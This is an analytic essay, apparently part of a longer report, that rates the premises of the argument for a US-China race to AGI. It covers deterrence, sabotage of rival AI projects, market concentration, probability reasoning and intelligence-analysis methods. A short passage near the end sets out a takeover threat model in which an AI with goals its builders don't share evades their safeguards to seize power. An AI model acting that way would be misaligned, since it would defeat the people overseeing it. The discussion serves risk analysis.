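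One reason was that the US had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, according to figures its government released decades later. Aircraft would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. The American public had also just been through a world war. A few people argued for attacking or threatening the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb, but the Truman administration never adopted the idea.

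The lead was also shorter than American officials had expected. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project had supplied detailed information about the bomb's design. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in mid-1953.

The comparison with the US atomic monopoly understates what AI might do in some respects. Unlike an atomic bomb, AI can help build better versions of itself. The United States was also limited in the 1940s in large part by how few atomic weapons it had, and a country with automated factories might not have that problem. Finally, American restraint during the four-year monopoly was partly a choice, which another leader, such as Stalin, might not have made.

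In another respect the comparison is too favourable to premise 3. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with before 1949, but China has many, so a country with a short lead in AGI would face a rival that could already destroy its cities. The US nuclear monopoly is a single case and can't settle the matter, but it is evidence against the idea that a large technological lead by itself leads to domination.

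### Sabotage and preventive attack

A rival that expects to lose can also try to delay the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and former Scale AI head Alexandr Wang, bases a policy on this. They expect that no great power would let another approach a monopoly on superintelligence. The threatened power would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each country would refrain from trying. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

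If they are right, a small lead is worth even less. In a close race, sabotage can change the result without ending a project. A country with a six-month lead loses half of it if hackers corrupt a training run and set the project back three months. A rival ten years behind would gain little from the same delay.

However, the threat may not be credible enough to deter anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Each would also struggle to get intelligence on the other's progress that was reliable enough to justify a war. There is no obvious time to attack, since a training run for a dangerous system may look much like the one before it.

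Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find two more weaknesses in deterrence. Attacks on data centres don't destroy improvements in algorithms or chip designs, so deterrence could delay AI but not stop it for good. As algorithms improve and companies learn to spread training over many sites, the large data centres that make good targets may become unnecessary. AI companies will probably also get better at defending themselves, perhaps with the help of AI. If that rules out quiet sabotage, a frightened government would have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing.

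Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to intervene. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be most likely if one side could plainly see the other's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. So the circumstances that would make a small lead most valuable would also give the rival the strongest reason to attack.

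Sabotage could also lengthen a lead. Mueller points out that a country which already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage, and a leader with much better hacking tools would have the means. This may be the most plausible way for a small lead to become a lasting one, because the leader would only have to keep wrecking the rival's AI projects, not defeat its army or find its submarines. But the rival would know or guess who was responsible, and it would still have its nuclear weapons. It could treat the attacks as a threat to its survival and respond by raising the risk of war, as in Fearon's auction. It could also move its research to hidden or isolated computers. The leader would have to keep stopping every project indefinitely, because the rival would need only one to survive.

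### The rating for each step

| Claim | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lead of a few months gives the leader somewhat better AI | Solid | Tests show it now, and the gap is modest |
| An intelligence explosion would turn a few months into a huge gap | Holds with caveats | AI research has to speed itself up enough, and rivals must be unable to copy the results |
| Much better AI gives the leader a much stronger military | Holds with caveats | This could be quick in hacking but would probably take years wherever armed forces need new equipment |
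| The stronger military lets the leader dominate a nuclear-armed rival before it catches up | Unsupported | Nobody has shown how the leader would escape retaliation |

Premise 3, that even a small lead is decisive, needs every one of these claims, so it is **unsupported**. The sceptical claim that no lead in AI could ever be decisive is also **unsupported**, because a country many capability levels ahead for many years might well find a way around nuclear deterrence, and Fearon's countermeasures don't rule this out. The evidence so far covers only small gaps, which give the leader better software but not power over its rivals.

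This rating removes the main reason to think that a pause of a few months would give China global dominance, though better AI could still help the United States defend its networks or its allies.

| Signpost | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Outside auditors confirm that each one-point gain on Epoch's index makes AI research more than 15% more productive | Raises the rating of an intelligence explosion, though the acceleration could still run into shortages of compute or data |
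| Laboratories cut the time between model generations from months to weeks without much more compute | Raises it; Ord suggests that governments require companies to report this time |
| American companies automate most of their research, and a year later Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind | Lowers it, because the explosion would be spreading to followers |
| An army goes from an AI's design for a major new weapon to using it in large numbers within a few months | Raises the rating of military superiority |
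| A navy shows that it can track all of a rival's submarines for months at a time | Raises the rating of domination sharply |
| Nuclear powers move submarines into protected waters such as large lakes, or build weapons that bypass missile defence | Shows that governments fear a first strike, but lowers the chance that one would succeed |
| Sabotage sets a leading AI project back by several months | Lowers the value of a small lead |

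A few months of accelerating progress would not be enough to raise the rating. Suppose an AI's measured ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that this type of growth need not reach infinity in a finite time, and that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of the curve whether it will. The generation time and whether rivals keep up would be more informative than the headline growth rate.

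## Is the outcome winner-take-all?

Under Premise 4, that the winner takes all, the first country to reach AGI would leave its rivals with very little even if it couldn't disarm them. It would win the customers and the best researchers, set the technical standards, and improve its AI too fast for anyone to keep up. A latecomer would be poor and dependent even if nobody had threatened it. In the RAND model of the race, this means that coming second is worth almost nothing.

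Most of the evidence is about companies, so it doesn't directly test the premise that one country will dominate. The United States loses no ground to China when Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, so one country might still dominate a market that no single company can.

### What could shut latecomers out

Advocates can point to four mechanisms, and each predicts something that an analyst can look for.

| Mechanism | Why the leader would pull away | What the data should show |
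|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | It spreads the cost of training over more customers | Smaller developers give up, and fewer companies stay near the top |
| Learning from users | More use brings more data, which improves the model and attracts more users | The most popular company stays ahead |
| Customer lock-in | Businesses build their software and habits around one model | Customers stay when a better or cheaper model appears |
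| AI improving AI | The best AI speeds up its developer's own research | The gap between the leader and the rest widens |

The arithmetic of scale is simple. Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion. If training costs *F* and serving one unit of use costs *c*, a company that sells *q* units pays an average of

*F*/*q* + *c*

for each. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose, with invented figures, that training costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. A company that sells a billion of these units pays $2 for each. A rival that sells a tenth as many pays $11, so the larger company could charge $5 and make money while the rival went bankrupt.

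### Who has had the best model

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for as long as 100 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and Epoch AI puts the median time in the lead at about seven weeks.

This makes the contest look more open than it was. Epoch AI counts a change whenever a new model takes first place, even if the same company made the previous leader or the improvement is tiny. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro beat its o3 by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's September 2026 list of record holders, nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another, and in the other eight one OpenAI model replaced another. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place since GPT-4 appeared, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of the time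 between February 2024 and June 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September but still didn't pull away. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 remained better at software engineering. By late October, Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November, and OpenAI released its next flagship eight days later.

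The number of companies that stay close to the leader is a better test of whether latecomers get shut out. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models averaged eight index points. In the September data, seven companies had a model within eight points of the record in August 2024, five in August 2025 and eight in August 2026. The 2024 count is generous because the index was rising more slowly then, and eight points represented over a year of progress. Three of the eight companies in 2026 were Chinese: Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

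Newcomers have also caught up. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 was within a point of the record. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 in July 2026, 11 months after GPT-5 came out. Meta has narrowed its gap with the leader, from almost 12 points in April 2025 to six a year later.

All the record holders were American, however, so the turnover shows that no company has locked in first place, but it doesn't rule out a country doing so. The fact that Chinese developers have stayed in the race, a few months behind, is more useful for assessing premise 4.

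### What happens to prices

According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of using a model that scores as well as GPT-3.5 on a common test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. If lock-in or scale protected the leader, it could have kept its prices high.

Competitors can now undercut a leading model within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and 47 days later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which matched its score on the Artificial Analysis index. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives average prices of $4.81 per million tokens for GPT-5.2 and $1.20 for Kimi K2.5. However, Kimi K2.5 scored five points below GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, so whether the two models performed equally well depends on the tests used.

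Customers move to cheaper models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models from many companies, the average price of a paid token fell by 83% between January and November 2026. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* reports that the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold while spending rose only 7.6-fold. This average reflects both price cuts and changes in what people buy, so it overstates how fast the price of any one level of ability fell.

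Prices for the best models have fallen less. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens of input for Fable 5.1 and $8 for the stronger Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' announcements. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 15 cents with $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, so some customers are willing to pay 27 times as much per token for a model that is a few months ahead. The difference in cost per job is smaller, because a weaker model may need more tokens to finish the same job. A South Korean think tank found that Chinese models cost about a thirty-fourth as much as top models per token of output, but about a quarter as much over a full benchmark run.

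Having the best model is worth a lot of money, but only until a competitor matches it. A company that wants to keep charging high prices has to keep producing better models.

### A few companies with most of the chips

The AI business is nonetheless highly concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share of a market, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a score of 2,770. Its estimates for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI, 12% for Anthropic and 7% for Google, which give 2,693. By this measure the market was about as concentrated in 2025 as in 2023, but a different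 company led it. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

Compute is even more unevenly spread between countries. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America put Chinese investment that year at up to $98 billion. By these estimates, American investment was roughly four to nine times China's.

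An old stock of chips gives little protection, because the world is adding computing capacity at a rate that doubles every nine months. If that pace holds, about half of all capacity ever installed will always be less than nine months old. The American companies hold their position mostly because they can keep spending, which they can do as long as investors expect a return.

Scale therefore works roughly as advocates say, up to a point. It limits the frontier to companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars, most of them American, but it hasn't reduced them to one. Open-weight models also weaken this effect. When a developer gives its weights away, any hosting company can offer the model and pay only the serving cost *c*, because the developer has already paid *F*.

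### How far Chinese open-weight models have spread

Latecomers can still compete in the market for open-weight models. In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Luong reports that by March 2026 developers had uploaded more than 100,000 models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen, more than from any Western model family. By August the Qwen team claimed more than 300,000.

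The download counts are less reliable. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, writes that Qwen was downloaded 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, published in the same Chinese state newspaper, Global Times, gives 3 billion as the total since Qwen began. Automated systems also download a model again each time they need it, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people use it.

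A better figure in the *Global Times* article comes from the South Korean think tank. Of 1,845 models that South Korean developers published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were adapted from Chinese models and 35.9% from American ones. In 2023, the shares were 1.2% and 79.5%.

Luong also repeats a rough estimate from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Casado has since explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups that use open models, which he thought were 20% to 30% of the total. That would be 16% to 24% of all start-ups, which is still a lot.

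On OpenRouter, Chinese models received 48% of requests in the week of 5 October 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%. Chinese models processed 87 trillion tokens that week and American models 19 trillion, according to World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠*. By early December the Chinese share of tokens was 73%. But people come to OpenRouter to compare prices, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. American models lead among ordinary consumers, with 81% of the AI app download market in the third quarter of 2026 in figures from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

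World Journal notes that popularity hasn't brought Chinese developers equivalent revenue abroad, and a company that runs Qwen on its own servers may pay Alibaba nothing. This matters for the argument that learning from users will lock in a winner. Luong thinks such learning favours China through two feedback loops. Chinese laboratories improve each other's published models, and factories and robots that use AI produce data that make the next models better. Chip controls hardly affect the factory loop because small specialised models need little compute.

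The loop between laboratories is well documented, but anyone can join it, including Americans. There is much less evidence for the factory loop. Luong's example is a Guangdong factory where AI reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that the AI is useful, but not that the factory's data improved anyone's models. She also reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu called China's good data "fragmented and scattered". Users who run a Chinese model on their own computers don't normally send their data back to its developer.

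### Spreading a technology or inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity matter more to the rise of great powers than dominance of new industries, because they raise productivity in almost every industry. Many historians emphasize new industries, where the country that innovates first earns monopoly profits. The gains from general-purpose technologies arrive over decades and go mainly to the country that spreads the technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. A country can spread it widely if it trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and connects them to researchers at the frontier.

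One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Germany should have been the one to do so if dominating a new industry were decisive, because its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes and its universities led in chemistry. But the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. Ding credits its many mechanical engineers, its practical engineering schools and its early agreement on standard sizes for things like screws. He also finds that American industry used much more machinery than British or German industry. By 1913 the United States produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Britain and Germany together.

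A critic can answer that the United States would probably have overtaken Britain anyway, because it had abundant coal, iron and oil and its population more than doubled in those years. Ding has only three main cases, and in each one many things changed at once. His theory is also about economic growth, and a narrow lead can matter more in war. For example, when the British navy cut off Germany's nitrate imports during the First World War, the German chemical industry made the nitrates needed for explosives.

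The most important objection is that AGI may not spread as slowly as earlier technologies, which people had to learn to use. If AGI can do the work of the engineers who install it, a country might not need a large skilled workforce to spread it. Factories and regulations would still slow its spread, as they do for weapons, but the delay could be years instead of decades.

Ding's theory implies that wide adoption decides the race, so reaching AGI a few months earlier would matter little. The theory still allows for a winner, since the United States stayed the largest economy for more than a century.

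### Which country is adopting AI faster

American and Chinese adoption are hard to compare because the surveys ask different questions and cover different age groups. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36% of the whole population. That August, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 were much lower, at roughly 28% of working-age Americans and 16% of working-age Chinese, though they probably miss many users of Chinese apps. All of these figures put the United States ahead in personal use.

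Business figures are also hard to compare, because the claim that over 30% of China's large industrial companies use AI leaves out small firms, which American official surveys include. Brookings describes China as ahead in putting AI into phones, cars and robots, partly because the same factories supply all of them. American companies are developing robots too. In November, Google DeepMind's robots sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

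Beijing has made adoption its priority with the AI+ Initiative, but that doesn't mean adoption is succeeding. Several inland provinces offered data centres electricity discounts of up to 50%, yet those data centres ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Ding has argued that China ranks much higher on measures of innovation than on how well it spreads new technology. So even if his theory is right, it doesn't follow that China is winning.

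### The best case for the premise

Someone who expects a winner-take-all outcome can accept this history and say that AGI will break the pattern. Today's market stays open partly because researchers can leave a leading company and start a rival, as the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines did. Once AI does most of the research, experienced people will matter less and chips will matter more. If every chip does the work of the same number of researchers, a country with 72% of the world's compute has about seven times the research capacity of a country with 10%.

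The leading companies could also stop selling their best models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers. Anthropic similarly restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2, to organisations it has verified. The companies say they are preventing misuse, but the restrictions also make distillation harder. A company with AGI might keep it entirely to itself, using it to design drugs or write software instead of renting it to competitors.

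The leaders show signs of speeding up. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted before Astra came out, projected an index score of about 168 for mid-November, with a likely range up to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174. The best Chinese model in Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3, scored 157. That 17-point gap was unusually wide, though newer Chinese models have probably narrowed it.

The Chinese response shows the limits of withholding. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from fixes that hadn't yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Still, anyone can download the model, and Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight models are only six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

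A head start in AGI doesn't compound by itself, even if the returns to AGI do, as advocates often add. Suppose two equal economies each start growing at 30% a year when they get AGI, and one gets it six months earlier. It will be 14% larger than the other after one year and still 14% larger after twenty. If the leader instead grows at 30% and the follower at only 20%, the leader is 2.2 times as large after ten years and five times as large after twenty. Premise 4 is therefore true only if something makes the follower grow more slowly for a long time. The leader could refuse to sell its AI and keep chips from the follower, or its AI research could keep accelerating, as in an intelligence explosion. A latecomer with its own AGI, or with a downloaded copy of somebody else's, would have no obvious reason to grow more slowly.

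Past market data can't settle whether the outcome is winner-take-all, because they come from companies that earn money by selling access to AI and whose human researchers publish papers and change jobs. If AGI removes both conditions, low prices and frequent changes of leader in 2026 will be weak evidence about 2036. For the same reason, advocates of the winner-take-all view can't cite today's concentration as proof that concentration will grow.

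### What people mean by winning

Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that none of the governments and companies racing for supremacy in AI has a clear idea of what winning would mean. People use "winning" to refer to at least three different contests.

| Contest | What the winner gets | Can more than one country do well? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Power to make rivals obey | No | Nobody is close |
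| Economic | The largest gains in income and productivity | Yes, since countries can grow together and trade | The United States leads in compute and probably in revenue; China is strong in manufacturing |
| Standards | Other countries build on its technology | Partly, because rival standards can exist side by side | American chips and closed models, Chinese open-weight models |

The contest over standards most resembles a winner-take-all market, because people want technology that works with what everybody else has. Luong warns that the United States could keep the best models and still lose the power to set technical standards. But lock-in is weak so far. DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a customer can switch between the two by changing a few lines of code.

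Applying evidence from one contest to another causes confusion. China's 73% share of tokens on OpenRouter is a success in the contest over standards, but it has no bearing on whether China could dominate the United States.

### The rating

The claim that a few companies, mostly American, control the frontier and most of the compute is **solid**. The claim that the first country to reach AGI would get a larger share of the benefits for some years **holds with caveats**. Customers pay a large premium for the best models, but followers have matched each model within months.

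Premise 4, that the winner takes all and a latecomer can't make up the loss, is **unsupported**. The turnover at the top and the spread of Chinese models don't fit it, and nobody has shown what would hold back a latecomer's growth after AGI. The sceptic's claim that the market will stay this open after AGI is also **unsupported**, because there is no evidence from a world with automated research.

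| Signpost | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One company leads Epoch AI's index for more than a year and its margin keeps growing | Raises the rating for companies, and for countries if the Chinese lag grows too |
| For a full year, no Chinese company has a model within eight points of the record | Raises it |
| A leading laboratory's revenue grows quickly while it keeps its best general model for its own use | Raises it sharply |
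| The price of matching last year's best model stops falling | Raises it |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu stop publishing their weights, as Alibaba has with its largest models, including Qwen4-Max | Raises it somewhat, because latecomers would lose their easiest way in |
| Countries that only buy or download AI gain as much productivity as the countries that build it | Lowers it |

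## Combining the ratings, and how such a check goes wrong

Premises 1 and 2 of the race argument, that China is pursuing AGI and that chip controls can preserve an American lead, hold with caveats. Premises 3 and 4, that even a small lead is decisive and that the winner takes all, are unsupported. An argument that depends on all its premises is no better supported than the weakest one. The race argument doesn't quite depend on all four, because premises 3 and 4 can partly replace each other, but nobody has produced adequate evidence for either. The argument as a whole is therefore **unsupported**.

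The caveats on premises 1 and 2 also make the rest of the argument harder to defend. Chip controls can probably add months to the American lead but not years, so advocates have to show that a lead of months is decisive, which is much harder than showing that a ten-year lead is. And without a national race, China would probably gain less from an American pause. If a premise earned its rating in a modest form, advocates have to argue for the conclusion from that same form.

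### What four likely premises add up to

An advocate might answer that each premise is still more likely than not. Suppose each is 70% likely. If the four are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all four are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

A person can therefore reasonably believe each premise and still think that the four together are probably not all true.

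If we don't assume the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. It would be 70% if the premises were always true together and false together, and it can't be higher because all four can't be true more often than any one of them is. It would be 0 if at least one premise were false in every case, which is possible because each is false 30% of the time and four times 30% is more than 100%.

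The calculation also gives too low a probability, because it requires both premise 3 and premise 4 to be true. If either is enough, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Multiplying that by 70% for each of the other two premises gives 45%.

Premises 3 and 4 are correlated, because a fast intelligence explosion would make both more likely. The correlation raises the chance that both are true, which helps an argument that needs both, but it lowers the chance that at least one is true, which hurts an argument that needs only one. For example, suppose an explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and each premise is 95% likely if it happens and 45% likely if it doesn't. Each premise is then 70% likely overall. If the premises were independent, there would be a 49% chance that both are true and a 91% chance that at least one is. With the correlation, those chances are 55% and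 85%.

Premise 2 is less likely to be true if premise 1 is. A Chinese government that was determined to reach AGI would buy every American chip it could, and rent or smuggle the rest. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 count against premise 1 but help to preserve the American lead. Suppose controls have a 60% chance of preserving the lead if China is pursuing AGI in earnest and a 93% chance if it isn't. Each premise is still 70% likely, but the chance that both are true is only 42%.

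| Assumption | All four premises true | Premises 1 and 2 true, and either 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The premises are independent | 24% | 45% |
| An explosion links premises 3 and 4 | 27% | 42% |
| A determined China also weakens the controls | 23% | 36% |

These figures are made up, and they leave out the premise that the winner keeps control of its AI, which an intelligence explosion would make less likely.

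Real evidence can also affect several premises at once. If Chinese companies could copy each American advance within weeks, chip controls would preserve little of the American lead, nobody would have time to use a lead, and latecomers wouldn't be shut out. Yet a strong new Chinese model is what most often persuades Americans that China is racing. Advocates then cite the model as a reason to hurry, although it is evidence against premises 2, 3 and 4. They can fairly cite it as a reason to tighten the controls only if the Chinese company needed a lot of compute to catch up. If it caught up through distillation or published methods, the case for the controls is weaker.

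### A small chance of a very large loss

The advocates' best reply is that the argument doesn't have to be probable to justify acting on it. People insure their houses against fires that will almost certainly never happen. If there were even a 4% chance that China would permanently dominate the United States, preventing it could be worth a great deal, and a president could hardly ignore the danger just because an analyst had called a premise unsupported.

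The reply is right that the size of a loss matters as well as its probability, but this applies equally to the losses that racing could cause. Let *d* be the amount by which racing reduces the chance of Chinese dominance, and *r* the amount by which it raises the chance of a catastrophe such as uncontrolled AI or a war. If dominance would cost *L* and the catastrophe *C*, racing is worth its risks only when

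*d* × *L* > *r* × *C*

To estimate *d*, an analyst needs the chance of Chinese dominance if the United States holds back. Suppose there is a 50% chance that China overtakes the United States, a 70% chance that China then keeps control of its AI, a 20% chance that it can turn its lead into dominance, and a 60% chance that it chooses to. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so they can be multiplied even though the steps aren't independent. The result is about 4%.

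Racing wouldn't reduce this to zero, because the United States could lose the race or lose its lead to spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of computer security, of which only the highest protects a company against a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally believed to be at level two or three. With security that poor, an American company that races may also advance China's AI.

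The table compares three people with different (invented) estimates, all of whom think that dominance and catastrophe would be equally bad.

| Who | Chance of Chinese dominance if the US holds back | Chance if it races | Extra chance of catastrophe from racing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alarmed about China | 10% | 3% | 2 points | Race |
| Someone in between | 4% | 2% | 2 points | Neither |
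| Someone alarmed about AI | 1% | 0.5% | 5 points | Hold back |

If the catastrophe were human extinction and the person alarmed about China thought it five times as bad as dominance, that person should hold back too, because 2 × 5 is more than 7. So a small chance of an enormous loss can justify restraint as easily as racing.

Racing might add to the danger because it makes stopping harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it hasn't built an AI more capable than it can handle safely. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to build one, but the warning is useless if the developer can't stop. A government that raced but kept the power to halt a dangerous project would have a lower *r*.

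The calculation also favours sceptics because several premises must all be true for racing to be worthwhile, while any one of several dangers is enough to make it a disaster. If racing added one percentage point to each of five independent risks, it would add almost five points to the chance of disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the five risks they describe rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

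But each risk depends on a chain of premises. For an AI to seize power, it has to have goals its builders don't share, be capable enough to succeed, and evade their safeguards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that some risks may be negatively correlated, since evidence that AI won't seize power could make misuse by its owners more likely. And most of the risks exist even if China races alone, so *r* should include only the risk the United States adds, either directly or by making China more likely to race.

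Other forms of insurance, such as better security for model weights, chip controls and safer nuclear command systems, could also each reduce the chance of Chinese dominance without speeding up American AI, so an advocate should count in *d* only what racing adds to them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *d* or *r*, so the reply doesn't settle whether to race. It also doesn't raise the rating, because it is an argument for racing even if the premises lack support.

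### Do structured techniques improve judgment?

The key assumptions check is a structured analytic technique. Another is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts score each piece of evidence against each hypothesis and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. A 2004 law requires American intelligence analysts to use such techniques. But Coulthart (2015) surveyed 80 analysts at one agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and a third said they never used the techniques. Analysts trained in them were more likely to use them.

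In their RAND pilot study, Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found that 18 used at least one technique. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while most of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This difference is partly true by definition, since the most common technique was to write alternative scenarios. Analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful anyway. Artner and colleagues did not check whether the papers' judgments turned out to be correct, and they don't claim that their results are definitive.

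One of the 18, a CIA paper, was built around a key assumptions check. It identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, as one might for the race argument, and challenged each. An appendix recorded the analysts' confidence in each assumption and any dissent. The RAND reviewers thought this would help specialists more than a senior official who wanted a single forecast. They also found that a National Intelligence Council memo relied on a questionable assumption, and thought a check would have improved it.

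Experiments on other techniques have given mixed results. According to Artner and colleagues, a military college study in 2000 found that structured hypothesis testing greatly improved accuracy in one experiment and hardly affected it in another. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, but only among people who weren't intelligence professionals.

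Coulthart evaluated 12 techniques using a random sample from a large body of research. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. The key assumptions check was not one of the three. He also ran an experiment, but with only 21 students.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, dispute an article in which Coulthart called ACH effective. They object that the supporting studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and rarely measured accuracy. In their own experiment, 50 British analysts estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four invented tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 traits were in it. Half used ACH, which they had just learned, and the other half worked however they liked.

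The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random guesses were off by 33 points. ACH users were much better at recognising which traits were informative, but their answers were no more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across all 50 analysts, removed 61% of the error.

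This experiment is stronger evidence than the RAND pilot because it had a control group and a problem with a correct answer. But it gave analysts exact figures, which they seldom have in intelligence work, and most of the analysts were new to the job. It also tested ACH, which uses a scoring method that a key assumptions check doesn't.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock raised two broader objections in a 2018 article. The first is that a technique designed to correct a bias can overshoot, so an analyst repeatedly warned about overconfidence may become too timid. The second is that every step in a technique requires a judgment, and different analysts will judge differently. This clearly applies to assumptions checks, because two competent teams could list different premises for the race argument and rate the same ones differently. Mandel also worked on the experiment,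 so the article isn't fully independent of it.

Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* defends the techniques because they make reasoning visible, so a commander can see how robust an assessment is. Until somebody shows that a key assumptions check makes judgments more accurate, its main benefit is similar, in that people who disagree with a rating can find the step where they disagree.

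### How a check fails

That benefit is lost if the analyst checks a weaker version of the argument than the one people hold. A sceptic could write premise 1 as "China has a secret Manhattan Project for AGI", cite the officials who looked for one and found nothing, and stop there. An advocate could write it as "China takes AI seriously" and call it solid. The usual sign of this mistake is that people on the other side don't recognise their view in the list. It helps to have them approve the wording before anyone looks at the evidence, and to rate the modest and ambitious versions separately.

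A sceptic can also choose premises because they are easy to doubt, such as "AGI will arrive by 2030", which isn't a key premise. Splitting a premise into many steps is harder to spot. An analyst who divides premise 3 into ten steps, each 90% likely, gets a combined probability of 35%, and can lower it further by adding steps. Analysts can guard against this by estimating the probability of the whole premise separately and investigating if the two answers differ greatly.

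Splitting a danger into a list of risks has the opposite effect. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues found that the average analyst's probabilities for the four tribes added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. People tend to assign more total probability when they consider possibilities one by one. Someone who divides "AI catastrophe" into five named risks may therefore overestimate the total, and the remedy is again to estimate the overall probability directly as well.

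If the participants already agree, discussion will not change their ratings. A group of defence officials might never ask whether a small lead is decisive, and a group of AI safety researchers might spend no time on what China would do during an American pause. Appointing a devil's advocate may not be enough. Coulthart rates that technique well, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it sometimes made groups more confident in their existing view.

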